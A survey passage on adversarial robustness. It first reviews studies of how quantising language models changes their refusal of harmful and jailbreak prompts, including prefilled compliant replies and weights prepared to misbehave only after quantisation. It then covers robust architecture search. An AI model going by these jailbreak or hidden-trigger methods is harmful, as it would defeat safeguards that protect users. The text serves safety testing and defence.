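Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about quantised models that write code. They tested 12 models with 350 million to 33 billion weights, before and after quantisation. They altered programming tasks by capitalising a few letters, substituting synonyms, or translating the task into German and back. In one example, changing "given" to "specified" made an original model write an incorrect program, while its quantised copy solved both versions.

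The quantised copy lost less accuracy than the original in 65 of 126 comparisons and more in 54, with 7 ties. (The paper's conclusion gives the copies' share as 59.72% instead of 51.59%, without explanation.) Fang and colleagues present this as a challenge to the idea that smaller models are weaker, but 119 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 36% of the time. The comparisons also overlap, because two of the four problem sets repeat the other two with stricter checks. The figures are good evidence against a large general loss of robustness, but not good evidence of a gain.

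The average also combines models that responded differently to quantisation. Those with 1 to 3 billion weights more often did better afterwards, and those with more than 7 billion often did worse.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues added random noise to the weights, and the quantised copies generally withstood more of it than the originals. The comparison may be unfair because the copies may have received much less noise. The researchers added noise only to weights that training could still update, and the library they used normally excludes quantised weights from that group.

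These results are compatible with those for Qwen3-4B, since a quantised copy can handle rewording well and still refuse harmful requests less often. The rewordings were random rather than chosen to fool a particular model, and the failures measured were faulty programs rather than harmful answers.

### Larger safety evaluations

In the largest recent evaluation, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) collected about 322,000 replies from nine models. Rounding to 4 bits left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lower in seven of them. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, from Tech Policy Press, describes tests of newer and larger models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, in which quantised copies still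 refused harmful requests. However, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto found in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* that quantisation consistently made models less safe.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer could skip safety tests on a compressed model that still wrote well. Of 45 compressed versions of six models, ten kept all or nearly all of their quality but refused harmful requests 11 to 68 percentage points less often. As with quantised image classifiers, the damage did not show up in performance on ordinary inputs.

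Quantisation may not fully explain the two largest losses Kadadekar found, both in copies of Llama-3.2-1B. Their refusal rates fell by 62 and 68 points, while their quality scores rose by more than 8 points. Rounding should not improve a model that much, so something else may have differed between the copies and the original, such as the software that ran them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the same model with another 4-bit method in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* and found that its refusal rate fell by only 0.4 points.

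Abbas and colleagues studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, mainly to find out how much of the reported damage comes from the measuring tool. Many studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. One such detector missed refusals from a whole family of models because the refusals contained curly apostrophes. After the researchers fixed it, the detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. Using human labels to correct that figure, they estimated that 2.6 points came from new harmful answers, 1.0 from harmless replies that did not refuse, and 1.1 from detector error. The estimate assumes that similar-looking replies are equally likely to be harmful at both precisions. The 100 human-labelled replies were too few to confirm this.

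Some systems also quantise the key-value cache, which stores a language model's intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), tested this on 11 models. The table shows how often four of them refused when given 320 harmful requests.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
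| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Refusal rates drop sharply at different bit widths in different models, so no single bit width is safe for all of them. The averages also understate how much the models' behaviour changes. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B refused only seven fewer requests than before quantisation, but it answered 23 that it had previously refused and refused 16 that it had previously answered.

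### Why copies with the same number of bits differ

Kaya tested whether changes in refusal come from the particular errors that rounding makes or from any disturbance of the same size, using three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 prompts written to get around safeguards, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the change was not simply a gain in safety. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, its 4-bit copy gave a harmful answer 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original.

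For Qwen3-4B, Kaya measured a rise of 3.8 points on the same 400 prompts, close to the 4.3 points in *Jagged Robustness*. The 3.8-point rise was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the quantised weights are W + E. Kaya built further versions with weights W + *a*E. Setting *a* to −1 reverses the sign of every error but keeps its size. For both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, the reversed errors moved compliance in the opposite direction from the real ones, although neither reversed result was significant on its own. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero. The direction of the change therefore depends on the exact pattern of errors, which differs between rounding methods even at the same number of bits.

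At *a* = ½, the Llama model was already 5.8 points less compliant, but the probability it gave to ordinary text had hardly changed. A standard quality check would probably not have detected this change in compliance.

### Testing the copy

Developers need to repeat safety tests on each quantised copy of a model, because a copy may fail a refusal test that the original passed. Known weaknesses are likely to remain, since attacks on an original image model usually work on its 8-bit copy too. Dong, Li and Guo showed that someone can prepare released weights to misbehave only after quantisation, so testing the copy matters even more when the weights come from an unknown source.

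The comparison should use the same prompts for both versions and count incoherent answers separately. It should also include harmless requests, so that a copy that refuses too much doesn't pass as safe. It needs more prompts than most of these studies used. A tester who ignored the pairing of prompts would need almost 1,200 for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14.67% to 19%. Counting the prompts whose verdicts changed between versions can reduce that number.

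Where memory allows, 8 bits is the safer choice. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies had a compliance rate significantly different from the original model's after correction for multiple tests. But when Kaya supplied the start of a reply, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions. If a copy answers a few prompts that the original refused, this is therefore not evidence that its safeguards have weakened overall.

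## RobNet: finding which wiring patterns resist attack

Compression starts from an existing network design. In 2019, Guo and colleagues studied how much the design itself affects robustness. They used architecture search mainly to produce a large sample of networks that differed only in their wiring, gave them all adversarial training, and looked for the wiring patterns that made networks hardest to fool. They then used those patterns to select a family of networks called RobNet.

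Later experiments confirm that a network's design affects its robustness. But RobNet's lead over hand-designed networks is often much smaller than it first appeared, and in one comparison RobNet does worse.

### From 268 million designs to 1,000 scores

The search covers designs of the repeated cell from the introduction to architecture search. The cell has two input nodes, which hold the outputs of the previous two cells, and four intermediate nodes, each of which can take data from any earlier node. This gives 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 possible edges (the arrows between nodes). Each edge can have a convolution, an identity link, both or neither, so a design is a setting of 28 on-off switches, and there are 2^28, or about 268 million, possible designs. The convolutions are separable, meaning that they filter each channel (each picture in the stack) on its own and then mix the channels, which takes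 far fewer weights than an ordinary convolution.

Training so many designs separately is impossible, so Guo and colleagues trained one supernet with all 28 switches available:

1. For each batch of images, turn off a random selection of switches, which leaves one sub-network.
2. Run seven-step PGD against this sub-network to make adversarial versions of the images.
3. Update the sub-network's weights on those versions, then turn every switch back on and repeat with the next batch.
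4. After training, pick 1,000 designs at random and let each inherit its weights from the supernet.
5. Fine-tune each design for three epochs (passes through the data) with adversarial training.
6. Measure its accuracy under white-box PGD on validation images.

Because the attack in step 2 targets a different sub-network each time, the adversarial examples aren't tailored to one design. The strength of the attack used in training also matters. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, scored 200 designs from a similar search space using supernets trained in two ways. With a PGD-trained supernet, a quick FGSM test ranked the designs in almost the same order as PGD did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. With an FGSM-trained supernet, the correlation with the PGD ranking fell to 0.085, too low for the scores to be useful.

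Training a supernet once and then fine-tuning the candidates is still a common way to evaluate designs, according to *HERCULES*, a survey of architecture search (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026).

### Denser cells did better

The 1,000 designs had an average robust accuracy of 50.3%, but many scored far lower. Guo and colleagues took the best 300 and the worst 300 and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups using only their switch settings. It classified 98.7% of these 600 designs correctly, though this is training accuracy, and leaving out the middle 400 made the task easier. Still, a linear classifier with only 28 inputs could not fit 600 random labels nearly as well, so the wiring does carry information about the scores.

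Almost all of the classifier's weights were positive, which means that turning on almost any switch made a design more likely to belong to the robust group. This led the researchers to a single summary number, the density:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} a_s.$$

*n* is the number of switches, and *a* is 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off, so the density *D* is the share of switches that are on. The two operations on an edge count separately, so *n* is 28 for the full cell. Robust accuracy rose strongly with density.

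A smaller cell with two inputs, P and Q, and two intermediate nodes, 1 and 2, shows how the formula works. It has five possible edges (P→1, Q→1, P→2, Q→2 and 1→2), so there are ten switches, two per edge.

| Cell | Convolutions | Identity links | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Q→1, 1→2 | P→2 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| B | Q→1, 1→2 | P→1, Q→1, P→2, Q→2 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| C | P→1, Q→1, P→2, Q→2, 1→2 | P→2 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

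Cells B and C are equally dense, but C has five convolutions and B has two. Identity links have no weights, so C has 2.5 times as many weights as B. Density therefore doesn't separate the number of connections from the size of the network, and either could affect robustness.

The 1,000 designs do not fully separate the effect of connections from that of size, because robust accuracy also rose steadily with the number of convolutions. The best evidence that connections themselves help comes from the linear classifier, which was fitted to all the switches together. Nearly all its weights were positive, so most of the identity links must also have been associated with greater robustness. A direct test would compare cells such as A and B, which have the same convolutions but different densities, but Guo and colleagues didn't report one.

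### Where to put a small number of convolutions

A direct edge connects a node to the next one in order, and a skip edge jumps over at least one node. In the small cell, Q→1 and 1→2 are direct and the other three are skip edges. Guo and colleagues sampled 100 designs at each of three budgets: small (up to about 7 convolutions), medium (8 to 10) and large (more than about 11). At the small and medium budgets, designs with a larger share of their convolutions on direct edges were more robust.

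They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that convolutions on direct edges make a deeper network from the same number of weights. If the small cell has only two convolutions and they sit on Q→1 and 1→2, data can pass through both in sequence. If they sit on P→1 and P→2, data can pass through at most one.

At the large budget the pattern was not obvious. The researchers suggest that density matters more there, but a simpler possibility is that the large designs varied too little for an effect to show. Only 4 of the full cell's 14 edges are direct, so a cell with six convolutions can have from 0% to 67% of them on direct edges, while a cell with 12 can have only 17% to 33%.

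### A quick filter for a much larger search space

In the second half of the work, each cell could have its own design. With *L* cells, the number of possible networks rises to about (10⁸)ᴸ, and fine-tuning even a reasonable sample takes a lot of computation. Guo and colleagues therefore looked for a quick measurement that could rule out poor designs before fine-tuning.

Their measure compares how data flows through a cell with and without an attack. For each pair of an input channel *a* and an output channel *b*, it multiplies the two values at every position in the picture and takes the average:

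$$G_{a,b} = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{s=1}^{h}\sum_{t=1}^{w} F^{in}_{a,s,t}\,F^{out}_{b,s,t},$$

where *h* and *w* are the picture's height and width. The full table of these averages is the "flow of solution procedure" (FSP) matrix. The researchers compute it for a clean image and for its adversarial version, add up the squared differences between the two tables, and average the result over many images.

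For example, suppose a cell has one input channel, one output channel and two positions. On the clean image, the input is (1, 2) and the output is (3, 1), so G = (1×3 + 2×1)/2 = 2.5. Under attack, the input is still almost (1, 2) but the output becomes (2, 2), so G = 3. The distance is (3 − 2.5)² = 0.25. A large distance means that the attack has changed what the cell does to its input.

Among 50 sampled networks, those with a larger distance in the deeper cells tended to have a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. The researchers then sampled 300 networks and rejected those whose average distance over the last ten cells exceeded 0.006, which eliminated more than three-quarters of the fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the remaining 68 and named the one with the highest robust accuracy RobNet-free.

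However, a network can also have a small gap because its clean accuracy is low, so predicting the gap doesn't necessarily predict robustness. RobNet-small, one of the networks from the first search, has a gap of 30.0 points and RobNet-free has 30.2, yet RobNet-free is 4.5 points more robust. The distance also depends on scale. Halving a cell's output cuts its distance to a quarter, even if the next layer doubles its weights to keep the network's decisions the same. Choosing the final network by its robust accuracy limits the harm from these flaws. But without a comparison against 68 networks picked at random, we can't tell whether the filter improved the result or only saved time.

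### RobNet beside hand-designed networks

For the other RobNets, Guo and colleagues kept only cells with a density of at least 0.5 and many direct convolutions, and picked the best of 50 at each budget. They then trained all the networks below with seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and tested them with 100-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
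| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 | 76.8% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 78.4% | 45.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 79.2% | 45.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 86.4% | 46.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 82.7% | 47.5% |
| RobNet-small | 4.4 | 78.1% | 48.1% |
| RobNet-large | 6.9 | 78.6% | 49.2% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.4 | 85.7% | 50.3% |
| RobNet-free | 5.5 | 82.8% | 52.6% |

RobNet-free beat DenseNet-121, the most robust hand-designed network, by 5.1 points with fewer weights. Each layer in DenseNet-121 receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, so its robustness fits the density result. On ImageNet, under attack with a budget of 4/255, RobNet-large kept 37.1% accuracy with 12.8 million weights, compared with 36.0% for a ResNet-152 with 58.2 million.

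RobNet-free has half as many weights as ResNet-18 but needs 40% more arithmetic. Ning and colleagues counted 1,560 million operations per image for RobNet-free and 1,110 million for ResNet-18. On a phone, RobNet-free would therefore save storage but probably not time.

The bigger problem is that the hand-designed networks could have been trained better. When Ning and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with their own settings, its accuracy under the same attack was 51.5% instead of 45.1%. That is only 1.1 points below RobNet-free, although their figures for RobNet-free match the original ones and probably come from the original training. They trained both networks themselves on two other datasets, and RobNet-free led by 8.1 points on photographs of house numbers but by only 1.1 on CIFAR-100. Its design seems to help, but how much depends heavily on the task.

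### RobNet under AutoAttack

All the scores in the original work come from PGD and similar attacks. There was no obvious sign of gradient masking, because adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy of RobNet-free were weaker than direct attacks, leaving the original network with 63.2% accuracy. But accuracy under PGD can still overstate robustness by several points.

*AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) describes a search that penalises sharply curved loss functions. It reports that after seven-step PGD training, RobNet-free kept about 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the network that the search found kept 50.0%.

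Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of RobNet against a hand-designed network of similar size in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained both networks with TRADES and averaged the results of three runs on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 84.6% | 55.9% | 51.7% |
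| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 | 84.6% | 52.8% | 47.5% |

In the original comparison, RobNet-large-v2 led this Wide ResNet by 3.4 points. Here it trails by 3.1 points under PGD and 4.2 under AutoAttack. The stronger attack, AutoAttack, explains only about one point of the reversal. Most of the reversal probably comes from the different training.

Even the choice of when to stop training can matter this much. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested a DenseNet-121 at two points in the same training run. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.3% at its best point and 47.2% at the end. That difference is as large as *AdvRush*'s lead over RobNet-free, so small differences between designs mean little unless the researchers used the same stopping rule.

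### Whether shared weights rank designs correctly

The density finding depends on the assumption that designs rank in roughly the same order with inherited weights as they would after separate training. Guo and colleagues relied on earlier research for this assumption and did not retrain a sample of their 1,000 designs to check it.

*FairNAS* (2019) gives reasons to doubt this. It measures agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of designs comes in the same order in both and −1 if every pair is reversed. Most supernet methods of the time scored very poorly, and one that used a lot of compute to partly train its candidates averaged only 0.474, which means about a quarter of pairs were in the wrong order.

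Fine-tuning should help, and *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) describes it as a response to unreliable inherited weights. However, Ning and colleagues could not reach the published accuracies with three epochs of fine-tuning. They also found that inherited weights gave meaningless scores until they recalculated the averages the network uses to normalise its activations. Fine-tuning updates these averages as a side effect, which may explain part of the large improvement Guo and colleagues saw. The 50 networks used to test the feature-flow measure were not fine-tuned, so that result is less secure unless the researchers corrected the averages in some other way.

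Searching with a supernet also tends to favour large designs, because the candidates differ in size. In Ning and colleagues' search space, the largest candidates did more than four times as many operations as the smallest. The best design at one size was not always the best at another. In a supernet with 24 starting channels, one design scored 59.4% (the average of clean and robust accuracy) and a second scored 57.2%. In a supernet with 64, the first scored 63.6% and the second 64.8%, although the first still did 25% more operations. Guo and colleagues made RobNet-large-v2 by enlarging a cell they had chosen at a much smaller size, which may be one reason it did poorly against the Wide ResNet.

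This bias seems to have little effect on the search's final result. When Ning and colleagues corrected for size by combining scores from eight supernets, the final network kept 53.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 52.6% from an ordinary search with one supernet. The bias is a more serious problem for the claim about density, because the densest designs are also the largest. To separate the effects of density and size, researchers would have to train sparse and dense cells of equal size from scratch. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) avoids relying on shared weights by adversarially training every design in a much smaller search space.

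### Searched networks without adversarial training

Adversarial training of the supernet also makes it hard to tell how much robustness comes from the wiring and how much from the training. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) raised this objection to RobNet, and *NERO-Net* (2026) repeats it for later searches. Devaguptapu and colleagues compared networks that had no adversarial training. The searched networks came from methods that optimized only for ordinary goals such as clean accuracy. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

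| Network | Origin | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Ten-step PGD | Self-adjusting PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 93.5% | 52.4% | 24.3% | 23.1% |
| DenseNet-169 | By hand | 94.7% | 53.5% | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| DARTS | Search | 97.0% | 58.5% | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| NSGA-Net | Search | 96.9% | 66.1% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| ProxylessNAS | Search | 97.9% | 51.7% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

Most of the searched networks did better than the hand-designed ones under FGSM, but all of them did much worse under PGD. On ImageNet, the hand-designed networks did better under every attack. A search that ignores robustness therefore doesn't automatically produce robust networks, although testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that it does.

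The hand-designed networks' accuracies of 23% to 26% are surprisingly high, though. Networks without adversarial training normally lose almost all their accuracy to PGD at this budget, and the one that Lin and colleagues tested with ten steps kept 1%. This suggests that something weakened the attack, perhaps gradient masking from very large class scores. If so, the hand-designed networks may be harder for PGD to attack without being more robust than the searched ones.

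### Depth and width

Guo and colleagues varied the wiring inside a cell but not the number of layers or channels in each part of the network. Huang, Wang and colleagues studied those numbers with a grid of experiments on Wide ResNet, which has three stages, each processing the image at a lower resolution than the one before. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks of layers and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10.

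Networks with more weights were not reliably more robust. Some with about 20 million weights were more robust than others with over 80 million, and networks with about 20 million differed in robustness by about 6 points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half the weights of the standard network, which has 5 blocks in each stage and ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage had a similar effect.

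Applying the same rule to a network found by DARTS cut the number of weights from 6.6 million to 2.5 million and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.2% to 55.0%. The original search did not find this improvement because, like the search for RobNet's cells, it did not vary the width of each stage.

These results limit the density claim. The largest networks in the grid were not the most robust, so size alone does not determine robustness. Where a network has its weights can matter more than how many it has, and density does not measure their location.

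Huang, Lu and colleagues extended the approach to more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks and found no substantial correlation between robustness and either total depth or total width. For a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, up to a point. This agrees with the advantage of direct edges in small RobNet cells, if that advantage comes from depth. The researchers used their measurements to design a network by hand with 19.2 million weights. It kept 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 7 points more than RobNet-large-v2 and 1.5 points more than an enlarged version of the *AdvRush* network.

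## Putting a robustness term into the search objective

Guo and colleagues sampled designs at random and kept those that did best under attack. A search can use its trials better if robustness is part of the score that guides it. AdvRush adds a robustness term to a search by gradient descent, and NERO-Net adds one to an evolutionary search. Both score designs without adversarially training them first, which saves much computation. After adversarial training, AdvRush's network was slightly ahead of its rivals, but NERO-Net's fell behind the network its search started from.

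### Searching by gradient descent

Gradient descent can't choose between operations directly, because an all-or-nothing choice has no slope to follow. DARTS, a widely used gradient-based search, gets around this by running every candidate operation on an arrow at once and mixing the results. It has eight options for each arrow: four convolutions, two kinds of pooling (which replaces each small patch of the picture with its maximum or average), an identity link, and nothing at all. The arrow's output is

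$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} p_o\, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}.$$

The formula on the right, called a softmax, turns adjustable numbers α into positive shares that add up to one. This lets the search adjust the choice of operation smoothly, in small steps. With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 58%, 21% and 21%. If gradient descent raises the second value to 1.5, they become 33%, 55% and 12%.

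The search has to train the network's ordinary weights w as well as the shares, which leads to two nested loops:

$$\min_\alpha \; L_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, \alpha).$$

The inner loop finds the best weights for the current shares, using half of the training images. The outer loop adjusts the shares to lower the loss on the other half, so that the search doesn't favour operations that only help the network memorise. Finishing the inner loop before every outer step would take too long, so the search alternates between one small step on the weights and one on the shares.

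At the end, the search keeps the operation with the largest share on each arrow and discards the rest, which in the example would remove 45% of the mixture. Gambella and colleagues note that the supernet's accuracy is therefore often a poor guide to the final network's accuracy. A robustness term measured on the supernet has the same problem.

### AdvRush: a penalty on curvature

In AdvRush, Mok and colleagues add their penalty on sharply curved loss functions to the outer loop. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

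$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and H, the Hessian, is the table that describes how the gradient itself changes. Suppose the loss is 0.1, its slope in the attacker's direction is 1, and the attacker can move a distance of 0.5. If the loss doesn't curve, it rises to 0.6. If it has a curvature of 8 in that direction, it rises by a further ½ × 8 × 0.5² = 1, to 1.6. Two networks with the same clean loss and the same gradient can therefore differ greatly under attack.

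The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Mok and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that the worst loss under attack rises with this eigenvalue if the clean loss stays constant, the approximation holds and the gradient points in the most curved direction. But the theorem compares different weights within a single design, while AdvRush uses it to compare designs, so the argument for the penalty depends on the experiments.

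For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries. AdvRush avoids computing them by measuring the gradient at two points and taking the difference:

$$L_\lambda = \big\|\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x))\|}.$$

The direction z is the one FGSM uses. Mok and colleagues set the distance h to 1.5, which moves each pixel value by about 7/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty therefore measures how much the gradient changes over roughly the distance that an ordinary attack moves an image.

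The search runs for 50 epochs without the penalty, because the loss surface of an untrained supernet contains no useful information. For the next 10 epochs, the outer loop minimises the validation loss plus 0.01 times the penalty. Only the final network gets adversarial training. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 after seven-step PGD training, with attacks at 8/255. P-DARTS is a refined version of DARTS.

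| Network | Design goal | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 11.2 | 84.09% | 45.86% | 43.22% |
| DenseNet-121 | By hand | 7.0 | 85.95% | 50.49% | 47.46% |
| DARTS | Accuracy | 3.3 | 85.17% | 50.45% | 46.79% |
| P-DARTS | Accuracy | 3.4 | 85.37% | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| RobNet-free | Robustness | 5.6 | 85.00% | 52.09% | 48.56% |
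| AdvRush | Both | 4.2 | 87.30% | 53.07% | 50.05% |

AdvRush's network had the best clean and robust accuracy. The paper's introduction reports a 3.04-point lead over RobNet-free under AutoAttack, but the detailed results show a lead of 1.49 points. The network also beat P-DARTS under PGD on three other image datasets, by 0.8 to 4.3 points.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the penalty. When Mok and colleagues varied the penalty's strength from a tenth of the usual value to ten times that value, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 49.1% and 50.0%. This makes the strength easier to choose, but one would expect a weaker penalty to help less if the penalty were responsible for the gain. AdvRush's network is also about a quarter larger than that of P-DARTS, which may explain some of the difference.

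Mok and colleagues also tried attacking the supernet during the search. The resulting networks kept 46% to 49% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53% for AdvRush. The researchers suspect that alternately fitting clean and altered images disrupted the search. But the networks had only 2.1 to 3.0 million weights, so they may also have been too small.

### A Lipschitz estimate, a certified bound and a direct attack

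Researchers have tried several other robustness terms in this kind of search. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, estimated the network's Lipschitz constant. Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2021), in *DSRNA*, calculated how large an input change the network can provably withstand. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) argues that such scores, including AdvRush's, measure robustness only indirectly. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, describe its successor, ARNAS, which uses the loss under attack directly. The last column below comes from their comparison, in which every network was trained with seven-step PGD.

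| Method | What the search computes | Search cost | Main weakness | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Estimated Lipschitz constant | About 0.5 GPU-days | The estimate is not a true limit, and results depend on settings | 48.59% |
| DSRNA | Certified bound | 4 GPU-days | The guarantee covers only tiny changes | 44.87% |
| ARNAS | Loss on seven-step PGD examples | About eight gradient computations per weight update | The network needs much more arithmetic | 52.66% |

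AdvRush scored 49.28% in this comparison, and P-DARTS scored 48.52%. Two of the three alternatives therefore did about as well as or worse than a search for accuracy alone.

Dong and colleagues estimate the network's Lipschitz constant from the constants of its operations, which are 0 for no connection, 1 for an identity link, and the largest singular value for a convolution. They average these constants, weighted by the operations' shares, then multiply the results over all the nodes and cells. The shares come from probability distributions, so the product is random too, and the search requires it to stay below a target with 90% probability.

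The product is not a reliable upper limit, because it also multiplies the factors of parallel nodes. If two parallel nodes each halve a change in their input, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the cell concatenates their outputs, and the combined output can change by up to 0.71 times as much as the input. The estimate is better treated as a score that penalises strong operations. Results also depend on how strictly the search enforces the estimate. Dong and colleagues found that weakening enforcement tenfold lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 53.3% to 45.5%, while strengthening it tenfold lowered clean accuracy from 83.9% to 78.7%.

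The certified bound in DSRNA comes with a proof. The method bounds each operation's output below and above with linear functions, then combines these bounds through the whole network to get a range for each class score. If the ranges show that the correct class must score highest for every input change up to a certain size, no attack of that size can succeed.

Each operation widens the gap between the two limits, so the guarantee for a deep network is very small. On CIFAR-10 the average certified change was 0.0049, or about 1.2/255, far below the usual budget of 8/255. The bound can still guide a search if designs with larger certified changes also resist larger attacks, but it doesn't prove that they do. Hosseini and colleagues also tried a penalty on the network's Jacobian, which cut the search from 4 GPU-days to 0.4 and gave almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack.

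Hosseini and colleagues report that the design found with the certified bound kept 59.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.1% for RobNet-free. However, they trained their own networks with a Jacobian penalty and RobNet with adversarial examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. When all the networks received the same adversarial training, DSRNA came last. The DSRNA network in that test had 2.0 million weights instead of the original 3.5 million, which may account for part of the drop.

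ARNAS measures robustness instead of estimating it as the other methods do, and it adjusts the balance between clean and adversarial loss at every step. The search computes the gradient of each loss, then finds the weighted average of the two gradients with the smallest length. For gradients of (3, 0) and (0, 1), that average is one tenth of the first plus nine tenths of the second, or (0.3, 0.9). A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses equally. If the smallest average is zero, no small step can improve both losses, and the search stops. The balance isn't fully automatic, because the search first multiplies the adversarial loss by a fixed 0.1.

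ARNAS also changes the search space. Most searches repeat one cell throughout the network, but ARNAS uses one cell near the input and a different one near the output. In the 40 designs it found, the early cells mainly used separable convolutions. The late cells tended to use dilated convolutions, whose filters skip over some pixels, and had no identity links.

Ou and colleagues attribute the gain in both accuracies to this division of labour, but their own tests suggest that the number of filters mattered more for robustness. With the usual numbers of filters, separate cells raised accuracy under PGD from 51.8% to 52.4%. Halving the number of filters in the last third of the network, relative to the first, raised it to 55.9%. Huang, Wang and colleagues also found that a narrower last stage makes a Wide ResNet more robust.

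The resulting network performs 1.27 billion operations per image, nearly twice as many as AdvRush's, although the two have about the same number of weights. Part of its lead may come from this extra computation. It did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, where its accuracy was 50.0% under FGSM but only 21.5% under PGD, below the 22.7% for P-DARTS. This large gap suggests that the network mainly learned to resist one-step attacks, although Ou and colleagues present the FGSM result as a success.

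### NERO-Net: evolving a network without adversarial training

*NERO-Net*, published in March 2026 by researchers at the University of Coimbra, trains every candidate normally and then attacks it, to isolate the effect of the design. The search also covers whole networks instead of repeated cells, so it can find layouts that AdvRush could not.

A candidate's genome is a list of units. It can contain an initial convolution, 1 to 30 units that process the image, and up to five fully connected layers before the output. A grammar defines what each unit may contain, such as 16 to 256 filters and either of two activation functions for a processing unit. The genome also records which of the previous five units each unit takes its input from, and training settings such as the optimiser and learning rate.

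Each of the five runs lasts 100 generations and starts from NSGA-Net, a network found by an earlier evolutionary search for accuracy. In each generation, the search makes four altered copies of the current parent by adding, duplicating or removing units, rewiring connections or changing settings. The fittest candidate becomes the next parent. Candidates train for 10 minutes by default and 30 at most.

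Fitness at first depends only on clean accuracy. Once the population's average reaches 80%, the search switches to a score that combines clean accuracy C with adversarial accuracy A:

$$F = \frac{17\,C A}{C + 16A}.$$

Here A is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under FGSM at 8/255. The score is a weighted harmonic mean of A and clean accuracy, C. Although C has 16 times the weight of A, a harmonic mean is sensitive to its smallest component, so a one-point gain in A raises the score more than a one-point gain in C while A is below a quarter of C. Above that level, a gain in C raises it more. The score therefore penalizes architectures that do poorly on either measure.

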